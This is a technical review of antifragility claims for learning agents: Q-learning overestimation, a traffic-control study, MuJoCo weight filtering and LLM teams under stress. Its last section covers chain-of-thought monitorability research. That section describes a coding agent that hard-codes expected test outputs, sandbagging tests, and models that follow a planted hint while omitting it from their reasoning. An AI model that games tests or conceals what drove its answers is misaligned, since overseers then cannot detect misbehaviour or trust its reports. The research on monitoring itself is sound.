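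Q-learning makes this error repeatedly during training, because it updates each estimate using the highest estimate in the next state. *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) derives the resulting overestimation from Jensen's inequality, since the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. According to van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Thrun and Schwartz had calculated its size in 1993 for errors spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. With $m$ actions of equal value and a discount of $\gamma$, the overestimate can reach

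$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

This is a third of $\gamma\varepsilon$ with two actions and 82% of it with ten.

Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that overestimation can occur without random noise. If several actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimates average zero but are not all zero, the highest estimate is always too high. They found large overestimates in DQN even on Atari games with no transition noise, where the errors came from the neural network's imperfect fit. These errors can change which action the agent prefers because they differ between states and actions, and each update passes them back to earlier states. Overestimating every action equally would not have this effect. In two games where the overestimates became extreme, the agent's scores dropped when the overestimation began.

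Their remedy is to keep two sets of estimates, using one to pick the action and the other to value it. If the errors in the two sets are independent, an overestimate in the first doesn't inflate the value taken from the second. This version, Double DQN, gave more accurate values and much higher scores in several games. But the second set was an older copy of the first, so their errors were not fully independent, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as partial. Fully separate estimates can instead be too low. If an error in the first set leads the agent to pick an inferior action, even a correct value from the second set will be lower than the best action's value.

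So variable rewards can inflate a Q-learning agent's estimates in this way, and they can also drive it away from a good option after bad luck, but neither effect is a benefit of variability.

### A success curve that bends both ways

Many response curves are convex in one part and concave in another. Suppose an agent's chance of success depends on the gap $g$ between its skill and the difficulty of the task, along the logistic curve

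$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

This S-shaped curve is convex where the agent usually fails and concave where it usually succeeds. If every task has a gap of −2, the agent succeeds 12% of the time. If half the tasks have a gap of −4 and half a gap of 0, the average gap is still −2, but average success rises to 26%, because success falls only to 2% on the harder tasks and rises to 50% on the easier ones. Around a gap of +2, the same spread lowers average success from 88% to 74%.

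The approximation overestimates success in the first case, predicting 28% instead of 26%, because the curve bends less sharply as the gap approaches 0. An even split between harder and easier tasks can't raise average success above 50%, however wide the spread around −2, because at best the agent passes all the easier tasks and fails all the harder ones. Taleb and Douady classify S-shaped payoffs as robust because the floor limits losses and the ceiling limits gains.

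As an agent improves, it can therefore move from the convex part of the curve to the concave part. The same mix of difficulties that raised its average score early in training will then lower it, even though the curve hasn't changed. Two studies that vary difficulty by the same amount could reach opposite conclusions because one used a stronger agent.

### Jin's definition for systems that learn

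So far, the response curve has stayed fixed while the input varied. Jin (2024), in *Preparing for Black Swans*, proposes a definition for systems that keep learning while their environment changes. It comes from online learning, the theory of making a long series of decisions with feedback along the way. At each step $t$, the system takes an action $a_t$ and suffers a loss $\ell_t(a_t)$. Its *dynamic regret* over $T$ steps is

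$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\ell_t(a_t) - \ell_t(u_t)\big]$$

where $u_t$ is the action it is compared with at that step, such as the best one available. The comparison can change from step to step, so a system that settles on one good action builds up regret if the best action keeps moving.

Jin measures variability, $V$, by adding up either how far the best action moves between steps or how much the losses change. A system is antifragile of order $K$ if, in every environment where the best action may change once every $K$ steps, its regret is $h(V)$, where $h$ is strictly concave and stays below $V$. Order 1 is the hardest to achieve because the best action can change at every step. Jin compares achieving it to perfect prediction.

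Performance is the best possible result $B$ minus regret $h(V)$. If $B$ is the same at every level of variability $V$, performance is convex in $V$ whenever regret is concave, because subtracting a concave function from a constant gives a convex one.

Performance can be convex in variability and still fall as variability rises. Suppose regret is $\sqrt{V}$. It is 10 when $V$ is 100 and 20 when $V$ is 400, so the system does worse when the environment changes more. It benefits when the amount of change varies between runs. If half its runs are at 100 and half at 400, its average regret is 15, compared with 15.8 if every run is at the average, 250. If variability can grow without limit, regret under Jin's definition can never fall as variability rises, because a concave curve that turned down would eventually go below zero, which the definition forbids. So unless the best possible result also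 improves, a system can qualify as antifragile while its results get worse with every increase in variability.

An agent can also benefit from variability without meeting Jin's definition. One example is the earlier choice between an option that pays 1 and one that pays $1+s$ or $1-s$, but with a new coin toss setting the variable payoff only once every ten turns. An agent can try the variable option on the first turn of each block, which pays 1 on average, the same as the fixed option, and then take the better option for the other nine. It averages $1 + 0.45s$ per turn, so it earns more as $s$ increases. But it loses $s$ on the first turn of every bad block, so its regret grows in direct proportion to the amount of change and it fails the definition.

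### Change that cannot be predicted

A lower bound is an amount of regret that every algorithm must incur in the worst case, and such bounds seem to make concave regret impossible. Suppose one of two options pays 1 and the other pays 0, and a fresh coin toss decides which at every turn. Any agent averages 0.5 per turn, while always picking the right option would earn 1. After 1,000 turns, the agent's expected regret is 500, and the better option has changed about 500 times. After 2,000 turns, both figures are about 1,000. Expected regret grows linearly whatever the learning method, because past tosses contain no information about the next one.

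The lower bounds that Jin reviews extend this to less extreme cases. One is proportional to $\sqrt{T(1+V)}$, which looks concave in $V$. But in an environment that never stops changing, $V$ grows in proportion to the number of steps, $T$. If the environment changes by one unit every $K$ steps, then $T = KV$, and the bound becomes roughly $\sqrt{K}\,V$, which is linear in $V$ again. Jin points out that this often causes confusion. Researchers who report that regret grows more slowly than time usually assume that the total amount of change does too, so the environment becomes calmer over time and their result is weaker than antifragility.

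Jin accepts that no algorithm can beat these bounds under their assumptions but argues that those assumptions are often too pessimistic. The proofs rely on changes that an adversary chooses or that are as hard as possible to anticipate, whereas real changes often have structure. Demand for electricity may follow the seasons, and a machine may switch between a few recurring conditions. If good and bad blocks strictly alternated in the ten-turn example, instead of being decided by a coin, an agent could learn the pattern, skip the test turns and stop accumulating regret even as the changes continued.

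Feedback can also help. Jin suggests letting a system adjust for a few steps after it observes the losses, or giving it more frequent sensor readings so it detects a change sooner. Some existing methods for environments with hidden conditions have regret that depends on the number of conditions rather than on how often the environment switches between them, but these methods don't work well when new conditions keep appearing.

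This reply works better for change that a system can learn to predict or detect quickly than for the black swans in Jin's title, which are rare, consequential events that nobody foresaw. Jin acknowledges that assuming smooth or predictable change may leave out such events, and hopes that fast adaptation afterwards can make up for it. Jin also argues that antifragility in nature is a reason to re-examine the assumptions, citing muscles that grow after exercise and immune systems that vaccines strengthen. But those examples involve moderate, repeated stresses of a familiar kind, so they don't show that any system benefits from changes it cannot anticipate.

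### What a claim of benefit has to show

The squared die's payoff depends only on the current roll, so the gain from variability ends when the variability does. The gain from vaccination lasts, because an immune system that has met a weakened virus responds better to the real one later. To detect a temporary gain, an experimenter can freeze a trained agent and compare its average performance in steady and variable conditions. Detecting a lasting gain requires training two sets of agents for equally long, one with variation and one without, and testing both under the same conditions.

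The two kinds can have opposite effects. For the one-parameter policy described earlier, the learning signal is proportional to $p(1-p)$. The table shows this for the logistic curve.

| Average gap | Success, all tasks alike | Success, gaps spread by ±2 | Learning signal, all tasks alike | Learning signal, gaps spread by ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.105 | 0.134 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.105 |
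| +2 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.105 | 0.134 |

When the average gap is +2, mixing the difficulties lowers the agent's current success but gives it more to learn from. When the average gap is 0, mixing them leaves success unchanged but cuts the learning signal by more than half. An agent's score during varied training is therefore a poor guide to whether the variety helps it learn.

For either kind of gain, the size of the variation matters, because a system that gains from small variations can lose from large ones. Taleb and Douady recommend repeating their test with progressively larger changes, because a bank that looks safe when the market falls by 10% or 15% may collapse at 20%. Jin likewise advises exposing a system to several controlled levels of stress instead of watching a single run. In a single run, an agent may improve while conditions fluctuate just because it has had more practice.

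The comparison also has to hold the average condition fixed. Suppose an experimenter replaces tasks with a gap of −2 by an equal mix of gaps of −3 and +1. Success rises from 12% to 39%, but the average gap also rises to −1, and tasks that all had that gap would give 27%. More than half of the improvement comes from making the tasks easier on average. Experimenters can easily make this mistake when they halve and double a quantity, such as the speed of a game, because the two values average to 1.25 times the original.

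Finally, the experimenter has to measure what the agent actually achieves. The agent's value estimates can rise with noise alone, as they do in Q-learning, and so can the rewards from a faulty verifier. Regret can also be misleading, because it falls when the best possible result falls, as it did in the mazes with walled-off cheese.

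## Tests of antifragility in trained agents

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) reported no known AI model that was antifragile in Taleb's sense, though it noted that some people might make the claim for learning methods that rely on randomness. Several papers have since applied the word to trained agents. Each of these claims can be tested by checking whether the agent's performance rose as conditions became more variable or more stressful. If performance only fell more slowly than a baseline's, the agent is more robust than the baseline, which can be very useful, but it is not antifragile.

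### Traffic control in a two-region city

The most detailed experiment comes from Sun, Makridis and colleagues (2024), in *Antifragile perimeter control*. Their simulated city has a centre and a surrounding outer region. In each region, the rate at which cars finish their trips rises with the number of cars up to a critical number, then falls as the streets clog, and reaches zero at gridlock. Every three minutes, the agent decides what share of the traffic heading across the boundary the lights should let through. For cars in the outer region bound for the centre, the number waiting changes at the rate

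$$\frac{dn_{12}}{dt} = q_{12} - u_{12}\,M_{12}$$

Here $q_{12}$ is the rate at which such trips begin, $M_{12}$ is the rate at which cars would cross if nothing held them back, and $u_{12}$ is the share the agent lets through, between 0.1 and 0.9. A second share, $u_{21}$, applies to traffic leaving the centre. Lowering $u_{12}$ protects the centre but lengthens the queue outside it.

The baseline was an earlier agent by Zhou and Gayah. Its inputs were the number of cars on each kind of trip and the demand for each kind, and its reward was the number of completed trips. Both agents learned by DDPG, which uses one neural network to pick the action and another to estimate its value.

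Sun and colleagues changed the inputs and the reward. They replaced demand, which a city can hardly measure in real time, with the rate of trip completion, the change in each number of cars since the last step, and the change in that change. They also added two terms to the reward:

- A damping term penalises abrupt changes in the shares by the sixth power of the change. A jump of 0.8 costs 0.26, while one of 0.2 costs almost nothing.
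- A redundancy term makes the agent stop short of the critical number of cars. It rewards the agent for approaching that number, but penalises it for approaching too fast or going past.

On a quiet day, the margin reduces completions only slightly, because the completion curve is nearly flat at its top. During a surge, the margin can keep the centre from becoming congested.

Each run had 75 episodes, and each episode simulated three hours of traffic. The first 50 were undisturbed. Over the last 25, the researchers steadily increased one of two disruptions. In the demand test, they added trips that began in the centre, reaching 12,000 extra cars in the last episode, about a third of normal demand. In the supply test, they reduced the capacity of the centre's streets, as bad weather or roadworks would. The agent kept learning throughout, but the researchers tested it in each episode before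 training it on that episode's disruption. They ran every scenario 25 times.

They scored the agents by total time spent, which adds up the number of cars in the network at every second, so lower is better. To measure antifragility, they calculated the skewness of the total time $x_i$ over the 25 disrupted episodes:

$$s = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{25}\left(\frac{x_i-\text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)^3$$

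They read a positive value as fragile, a negative value as antifragile, and zero as neither. In two of the four scenarios below, they also multiplied each disruption by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15.

| Disruption | Average time saved against the baseline | Time saved at the peak | Skewness, new agent | Skewness, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, steady growth | 10.7% | 27.6% | 0.43 | 0.84 |
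| Demand, random factor | 11.9% | 22.6% | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Supply, steady growth | 18.5% | 41.9% | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Supply, random factor | 15.3% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.75 |

(For supply disruptions with steady growth, the paper's conclusion gives the new agent's skewness as 0.46 instead of 0.54.)

### Why the traffic agent is robust and not antifragile

Every skewness value in the table is positive, so the new agent is fragile by the researchers' measure, though less so than the baseline. They call it "relatively more antifragile" and accept that fully antifragile traffic control may be impossible, because a large enough disruption will overwhelm any road network.

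The savings grow with the disruption, but that alone doesn't show that the agent gains from stress. If the baseline's total time rises from 100 to 200 while the new agent's rises from 95 to 145, the saving grows from 5% to 27.5%, even though both agents have got slower.

Even a negative skewness would not have shown that the agent improved with disruption, because skewness reflects how a curve bends, regardless of whether it rises or falls. If total time rose with the square root of the disruption over 25 equal steps, its skewness would be about −0.48, and the agent would count as antifragile even though traffic got worse at every step. If total time fell by the same amounts instead, the skewness would be about +0.48, and the agent would count as fragile even though it improved at every step.

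The measure also becomes misleading near gridlock. Once the network is gridlocked, total time rises only linearly, so the skewness levels off and then drifts back towards zero. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and say their method is unsuitable for disruptions that quickly cause gridlock.

The random factor provides a more direct test because it varies the size of the disruptions while leaving their average about the same. Sun and colleagues rotated the list of factors between runs, so that over the 25 runs every episode received each factor once. The new agent did somewhat worse with the random factor than without it, under both kinds of disruption. Only the baseline controller appeared to benefit, at the peak of the supply disruption. Its response there was convex because it had already failed. Traffic was in gridlock, so a larger disruption did little further harm, while a smaller one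 let some traffic move.

### What produced the traffic agent's advantage

The redundancy term is the part of the design closest to Taleb's ideas, but it explains little of the time saved. With its weights set to zero, total time at the peak of the supply disruption was 7.84 × 10⁷ car-seconds, compared with 7.59 × 10⁷ with the chosen weights, a difference of 3%. The reported saving of 41.9% implies a baseline of about 13.1 × 10⁷, so the agent would have saved about 40% without the term. Skewness changed more, from 0.67 to 0.54. Weights 100 times larger made both total time and skewness worse than having no redundancy term.

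Most of the saving must therefore come from the other changes, probably the new inputs. Sun and colleagues found that the baseline mainly followed the usual daily pattern of demand. In the most disrupted episodes, it began letting cars back into the centre soon after the normal peak, when the centre was still overfull. The new agent held them back for longer. This is a good result, but an agent can make better decisions because it has more useful information, without being antifragile.

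The result also depends heavily on the learning rate. The table shows the effect of changing the initial rates of both networks under the demand disruption.

| Initial learning rates | Total time at the peak (car-seconds) | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 and 0.001 | 2.23 × 10⁸ | 0.98 |
| 0.008 and 0.004 | 1.04 × 10⁸ | 0.43 |
| 0.032 and 0.016 | 1.00 × 10⁸, or training failed | 0.40, or training failed |

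At a quarter of the chosen rates, total time more than doubled. It was also far above the baseline's, which the 27.6% saving puts at about 1.44 × 10⁸. The slower agent may have adapted too slowly to the growing disruption, or it may not have finished learning in the 50 quiet episodes; results at the peak alone can't separate the two. Higher rates sometimes did slightly better but could make the updates grow out of control. (The paper is inconsistent about which of the two chosen rates belongs to which network.)

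Within these limits, the agent seems robust. The same additions reduced total time by roughly 25% to 35% when the researchers combined them with other learning methods. The agent also did better than the baseline in a simulation based on traffic data from Zurich, where the largest of ten disruptions added 24.5% to demand. However, a conventional controller also performed well. It planned ahead with a mathematical model of the traffic, estimating the lost capacity as it went, and saved 31.6% at the peak of the supply disruption.

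The study can't show that disruption improved the agent, because it has no comparison group trained for 75 quiet episodes. Bono and colleagues' Pac-Man experiments included quiet-trained agents for this kind of comparison.

*Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025), a drone study, defines a system as antifragile if its expected reward improves over time in response to stronger or unfamiliar attacks on its observations. This definition does not compare the system's reward under attack with its reward without one, so an agent whose reward dropped from 100 to 60 when an attack began and then recovered to 80 would satisfy it. The paper's agent switches among fixed policies, each trained for a different strength of attack. According to the paper's theorem, the expected reward rises as the agent learns which policy to use, assuming that the strength of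 the attack changes slowly or stays constant for long stretches.

### Network weights that an agent does better without

ul Abdeen and Jin (2025), in *Fragile, Robust, and Antifragile*, apply the word to individual parameters of a network. They trained agents with Proximal Policy Optimization on three tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a running "half-cheetah". After training, they set some of the network's weights to zero and measured the change in return. They used three filters:

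- The *high-pass filter* removes all weights smaller than a threshold.
- The *low-pass filter* removes all weights larger than a threshold.
- The *pulse-wave filter* removes only weights within a narrow band of sizes.

They repeated the measurements while attacking the agent's observations. The attack calculates which small change to each observation would most reduce the agent's confidence in its action, then shifts the observation in that direction by an amount $\varepsilon$. If $J$ is the return, $\theta$ the original weights and $\tilde\theta$ the filtered ones, the two scores are

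$$S_{\text{clean}} = J(\tilde\theta) - J(\theta), \qquad S_{\text{attacked}} = J^{\varepsilon}(\tilde\theta) - J^{\varepsilon}(\theta)$$

The removed weights count as fragile if the score is negative, robust if it is near zero, and antifragile if it is positive. A positive score means the agent performs better without those weights.

The high-pass filter gave large negative scores in all three tasks, as expected, since most weights are small and even a low threshold removes most of the network. The low-pass filter gave positive scores for the walker and the hopper at some thresholds, mostly between 2 and 4, where it removes only a few unusually large weights. These scores were slightly smaller under attack but stayed positive. For the half-cheetah, the pulse-wave filter gave positive scores in one band without an attack, but mostly negative ones under attack.

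A score can be positive even when the attack hurts the agent. Suppose an agent's return is 2,000 normally and 500 under attack, and removing some weights raises these to 2,100 and 650. The scores are +100 and +150, but the attack still lowers the filtered agent's return by 1,450. In the experiments, attacks reduced every unfiltered agent's return, the hopper's to nearly zero and the half-cheetah's from about 2,500 to 1,500.

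ul Abdeen and Jin also calculate a third score that comes closer to the right question, the filtered agent's return under attack minus its return without one. With the low-pass filter this difference was small, which is what robustness would look like. With the pulse-wave filter it swung sharply in both directions, so at some thresholds the attacked agent apparently did better. But the researchers tried many thresholds and don't report how much the results vary between training seeds, so some positive values could be chance.

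The stress here is also a single edit to a finished network, which learns nothing from it. Removing large weights helped even without an attack, so training had probably left a few of them at harmful values. This result doesn't show whether the agent would have benefited from more volatile training. Ul Abdeen and Jin say they are working on filtering during training, which could be tested for such a benefit.

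### Language-model teams under confusing instructions

de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez (2026), in *When Stress Becomes Signal*, are unusually clear that their systems got worse under stress. Their method, CAFE, looks for what they call an "antifragility-compatible" regime, in which the response to stress has a structure that some later learning method might exploit.

One test used 50 requests to assess the risks of a bank, along with ten harder versions of each. The harder versions combined four kinds of stress in random amounts: contradictory claims, too much detail, ambiguous references and out-of-date figures. Five systems answered the requests. One was a single model, and the other four were teams: specialists in different kinds of risk; an optimist and a pessimist with an arbitrator; a debate with a controller that could demand a stricter answer; and three independent analysts whose answers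 another model combined. An automatic judge scored every answer for coherence, well-founded new inferences, handling of contradictions and preservation of structure.

The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the judge's scores from the amounts of stress. They ran it in reverse, asking which amounts of stress would best explain the scores that each answer received. Finally, they compared the spread of these reconstructed amounts with the spread of the amounts they had actually used. Their "distributional Jensen gap" is

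$$G = \text{total variance of reconstructed stress} - \text{total variance of designed stress}$$

A gap above 0.01 counts as antifragility-compatible.

| System | Fall in judged quality | Gap | Typical error of the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 31.8% | 0.079 | 0.104 |
| Optimist and pessimist | 33.7% | 0.078 | 0.113 |
| Debate with controller | 32.6% | 0.081 | 0.115 |
| Risk specialists | 32.8% | 0.087 | 0.116 |
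| Independent analysts | 35.4% | 0.098 | 0.129 |

Every system lost about a third of its judged quality, so none passed the test. Every gap was positive, with a confidence interval well above 0.01. The independent analysts had both the largest fall in quality and the largest gap, which de la Chica and colleagues interpret as the greatest opportunity for later learning.

There is a simpler explanation for the positive gaps, which is noise in the scores. Suppose there is one kind of stress, $x$, and the judge's score is $bx + e$, where $e$ is random error. The reconstruction looks for a value $\hat x$ that explains the score without straying too far from the true $x$, with a weight $\lambda$ on the second aim. The best value is

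$$\hat x = x + \frac{b\,e}{b^2+\lambda}$$

If the error is unrelated to the stress, the variance of $\hat x$ is the variance of $x$ plus a contribution from the error. In this simple case, the gap is always positive, even if the system's response to stress has no hidden structure. The actual calculation uses four kinds of stress and a curved formula, and it limits how extreme the reconstructed values can be, so noise may not explain the whole gap. But the formula accounted for less than half of the variation in the scores on average, and the gap was larger for systems it fitted worse, except that the first two rows of the table are out of order.

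Resampling the same data to get confidence intervals doesn't remove this problem, because every resample contains the same noise. A better check would be to simulate scores from the fitted formula plus random error, run the reconstruction on them and see how large a gap appears. De la Chica and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only banking, relied on one automatic judge and did not build the learning method that would use the signal. Until someone builds that method, a positive gap isn't evidence that a system can improve from stress.

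### The case for controlled exposure to rare events

None of these experiments shows an agent gaining from disruption, but Jin and Lee (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that AI safety should aim for systems that do. They object to testing a system once against a fixed set of threats and then treating it as safe, because attackers and environments change, and a system that never meets new challenges may lose its ability to handle them. Once a system is in use, they want it to keep undergoing controlled exposure to rare events, safe stress tests and monitoring for new kinds of attack.

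The central quantity is the *robustness gap*, the difference in real value between the best possible policy and the policy that looks best to the developers. The two policies differ because developers misjudge both how likely rare events are and how bad they would be. Suppose developers value their policy at 100 when it is really worth 40, and they value the truly best policy at 90 or more. If their estimate for the best policy is off by at most 5, that policy is really worth at least 85, so the gap is at least 45. More training based on the same misjudgments won't close the gap.

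Jin and Lee call a failure caused by a large gap a black swan, and argue that such failures are inevitable in complex systems. The theorem they cite shows only that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, some misjudgement exists that would make a disastrous policy look best, not that developers will make it. Their practical examples, such as the prompts that get past a language model's safeguards within days of each new fix, are more persuasive.

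In their definition, a system is antifragile if its average gap,

$$\mathcal{R}(T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t,$$

falls as the number of updates $T$ grows, and fragile if it rises. Here $\Delta_t$ is the average gap during period $t$. This differs from the definition that Jin had proposed a year earlier, which asked how regret depends on the amount of change. The new one doesn't mention change at all, so a system that steadily improved in a perfectly constant world would qualify.

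An obvious objection to learning from failure is that a system can't learn from an accident that destroys it or the people who depend on it. Jin and Lee discuss a milder version, that reliability and security call for caution rather than experiments. They reply that they would keep the usual safeguards and add tests in simulated or small-scale settings, which allow "recoverable failures". For hospitals and power grids, they suggest detailed simulations and isolated test networks. If a live test is necessary, they recommend starting with a small group of users or less critical tasks, with consent and a fallback in place.

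This approach works well for failures that a simulation can reproduce or that start small. It works less well for the black swans that motivate the paper, because the people who build the simulation may not foresee them either. To address this, Jin and Lee propose bringing in outside testers and adding each new failure or near miss to the simulation, which works if a warning comes before the disaster. A limited release also helps only when the harm grows with the number of users. If a single copy of a system could do irreversible damage, releasing it to a few people would offer little protection.

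Their definition doesn't distinguish recoverable failures from unrecoverable ones. If the gap is 1,000 in the first period and 1 in every later period, the average falls with each update, so the system counts as antifragile whatever happened in the first period. Taleb and Douady's definition is stricter here because it also requires limited sensitivity to variation on the loss side.

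## Training variety and the monitoring of written reasoning

Jin and Lee's plan to learn from near misses works only if overseers notice them, and an agent's actions don't always reveal them. Suppose a coding agent passes its unit tests by writing a program that detects the tests and returns the expected values. A reviewer might see nothing wrong with the program. But if the agent described this trick in its chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote out before writing the program, anyone who reads that reasoning will see the trick. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that checking chains of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking actions and outputs alone.

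Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell from a model's reasoning what drove its answer. The overseer is usually a second language model, called the monitor. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, not monitorability, so any change in monitorability is a side effect. Its size seems to depend on the variety and kind of training questions.

### Scoring monitorability with planted hints

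The usual score is g-mean², which Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability*. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) uses a version in which a model answers the same question several times with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and several times without it. One hint is a claim that a Stanford professor favours option B, and another looks like leaked grading code that accepts only B. The monitor reads the reasoning behind each answer and judges whether the hint influenced the answer.

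Suppose a model chooses B in 10 of 100 attempts without the hint and in 50 of 100 with it. The hint has raised the rate by 40 points, so it accounts for at least 40 of the 50 hinted B answers. The monitor flags 24 of those 50, or 48%. Dividing by the share that the hint accounts for, 40/50 = 0.8, gives a true-positive rate of 0.6. The monitor also correctly leaves alone 90% of the hinted attempts that ended in another answer and 90% of the attempts without a hint. The score combines these as

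$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR}\times\sqrt{\text{TNR}_{\text{hint}}\times\text{TNR}_{\text{no hint}}} = 0.6 \times \sqrt{0.9\times 0.9} = 0.54$$

where TPR is the true-positive rate and the TNRs are the two true-negative rates. A monitor that flags everything, or nothing, scores 0. A monitor that tossed a coin would still score about 0.31 in this example, although its Youden's index would be 0, so a g-mean² of 0.3 can be worth very little.

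The true-positive rate of 0.6 is also a best case, because it assumes that all 24 flagged answers were among the 40 that the hint caused. If 10 of the 24 would have been B anyway, the monitor caught only 14 of the 40, or 35%. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, proved that the standard formula gives an upper bound on the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor detects, and derived the matching lower bound. With the lower bound, the score in the example would be 0.32 instead of 0.54.

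Small samples also make the score less reliable. It is meant to skip questions on which the hint had no effect, but these are hard to identify because Xiong and colleagues took only four hinted answers per question. If the model chooses B a quarter of the time with or without the hint, four attempts in each condition will make the hint appear to work on about a third of questions. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues released a filter that makes the estimates less sensitive to questions where noise dominates.

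### Training on one subject or several

Earlier studies had found that monitorability often rises early in reinforcement learning and then levels off or falls. Xiong and colleagues tested how much this depends on the training data. They used two small models that could already write long chains of thought, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In separate runs, they trained each model with GRPO on 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 programming problems, 3,600 science problems or 5,000 instruction-following tasks with requirements that a program can check. Other runs combined all four sets, or all except instruction-following. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the right format.

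The table shows the change in g-mean², averaged over both models and over tests in science, programming and general knowledge. The first column gives the largest improvement over the starting model in the first 300 steps. The second compares the remaining 500 steps with that peak.

| Training data | Early gain | Late gain |
|---|---|---|
| All four sets | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction-following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
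| All except instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Programming only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Training on all four sets gave the largest total gain, 0.24, and the gains continued the longest. Xiong and colleagues conclude that diverse data and instruction-following data both help. But the full mixture differs from the single-subject sets in both respects, so the comparison can't show how much of its larger gain is due to variety.

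The mixture without instruction-following data is a better test of variety. Its total gain was 0.17, well above mathematics or science alone but only 0.02 above programming alone. The peak scores of the two models also disagree:

| Training data | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following only | 0.603 | 0.388 |
| All except instruction-following | 0.542 | 0.420 |
| All four sets | 0.633 | 0.500 |
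| All except instruction-following, then instruction-following | 0.639 | 0.566 |

Training on the three other subjects without instruction-following data worked better than instruction-following data alone for the DeepSeek model, but worse for Qwen3-4B. Adding instruction-following data to the three subjects raised the peak by 0.08 to 0.09 in both models, the most consistent effect in the table. Adding the three subjects to instruction-following data raised it by 0.11 in the DeepSeek model but by only 0.03 in Qwen3-4B.

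Variety is also confounded with repetition. Every run in the first table had 800 steps, so if each step used 128 questions, a model trained on 5,000 questions saw each one about 20 times, while a model trained on all 18,600 saw each one about five or six times. Fewer repetitions might help by themselves, and a single-subject set of 18,600 questions would have tested this. The last row of the second table has a similar problem, because those models trained for 1,200 steps. The tables also don't report the spread between random seeds, so it is hard to tell whether a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 is more than noise.

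Some training made monitorability worse. When Qwen3-4B was trained only on science, its monitorability fell slightly on science tests and much more on programming and on a sandbagging test, in which the prompt gives the model a reason to hide what it knows. Capability and monitorability also did not always rise together. Among the DeepSeek model's checkpoints (versions saved during training), the more skilled ones were easier to monitor in mathematics but often harder to monitor elsewhere. Training the model only on instruction-following raised its monitorability but clearly lowered its performance on other tasks.

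### Varied data and narrower behaviour

Xiong and colleagues attribute much of the gain to a narrowing of the model's responses. They measured this with entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token:

$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. With two possible tokens, the entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.06 if one of them has a probability of 99%. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy because it makes rewarded answers more likely at the expense of others.

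In most of the tests, checkpoints with lower entropy had higher monitorability. The correlation between the two was about −0.82 for the DeepSeek model on medical exam questions. The proposed explanation is that the model settles into a few regular ways of reasoning, which a monitor can follow more easily. So training on a wide range of questions can go together with less varied responses to each one. The robot hand that OpenAI trained in varied simulations instead learned to adjust its behaviour to the simulation it was in.

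The evidence that narrowing raises monitorability is only correlational. Entropy and monitorability both change during training, so they could be correlated without one affecting the other. Narrowing also can't be enough on its own, since a model could settle into a habit of following hints without mentioning them. An experiment could test whether narrowing is a cause by keeping entropy high during training, for example with a bonus for varied output, and checking whether monitorability still rises.

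Xiong and colleagues also examined attention, the weight that a model gives to earlier parts of the text as it writes. Monitorability was higher when both the reasoning and the answer gave more weight to the prompt, and lower when the answer gave more weight to the reasoning. The second result is the opposite of what one would expect if the answer were coming to depend more on the reasoning. The hints are in the prompt, so a model that gives more weight to the prompt may mention them more often even if its reasoning has no more influence on its answer. The researchers warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability".

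As a check, they replaced the conclusion of a piece of reasoning with a different one and tested whether the model's answer changed to match. Qwen3-4B checkpoints that did well on this test mostly had a high g-mean² too. For the smaller DeepSeek model, the test and g-mean² agreed in mathematics but less consistently on general questions. The rise in g-mean² therefore seems to reflect something real in Qwen3-4B, but what it reflects in the DeepSeek model is less clear.

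### Hard problems and long responses

Difficulty had a larger effect than most of the differences between mixtures. Xiong and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model for 400 steps on easy, hard or mixed sets of mathematics problems. The easy problems had 8 to 16 correct answers in 16 attempts, and the hard ones had 1 to 8.

| Training problems | g-mean² on mathematics | Average g-mean² over four subjects |
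|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Mixed | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Hard | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The model trained on hard problems also performed much worse. Xiong and colleagues suggest that correct answers were too rare for training to narrow the model's responses.

Very hard problems plausibly produce too little reward variance for training to change the model much, though the study did not measure this. But low variance can't explain the whole difference between easy and hard problems, because a problem with a 1-in-16 success rate has the same reward variance as one with a 15-in-16 success rate.

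The effect of training may also depend on the starting success rate. In the one-parameter policy described earlier, raising the success rate from 10% to 50% makes the outcome less predictable, and raising it further to 90% makes it more predictable. If language models behave similarly, successful training on hard problems would first widen the range of responses and narrow it only later, perhaps after more than 400 steps.

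Models were also harder to monitor on harder test questions. On logic puzzles of three sizes, g-mean² fell as the puzzles got larger. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model that can't work out the answer may rely on the hint and leave that out of its written reasoning. If so, monitoring is weakest on the problems whose answers are hardest for an overseer to check independently.

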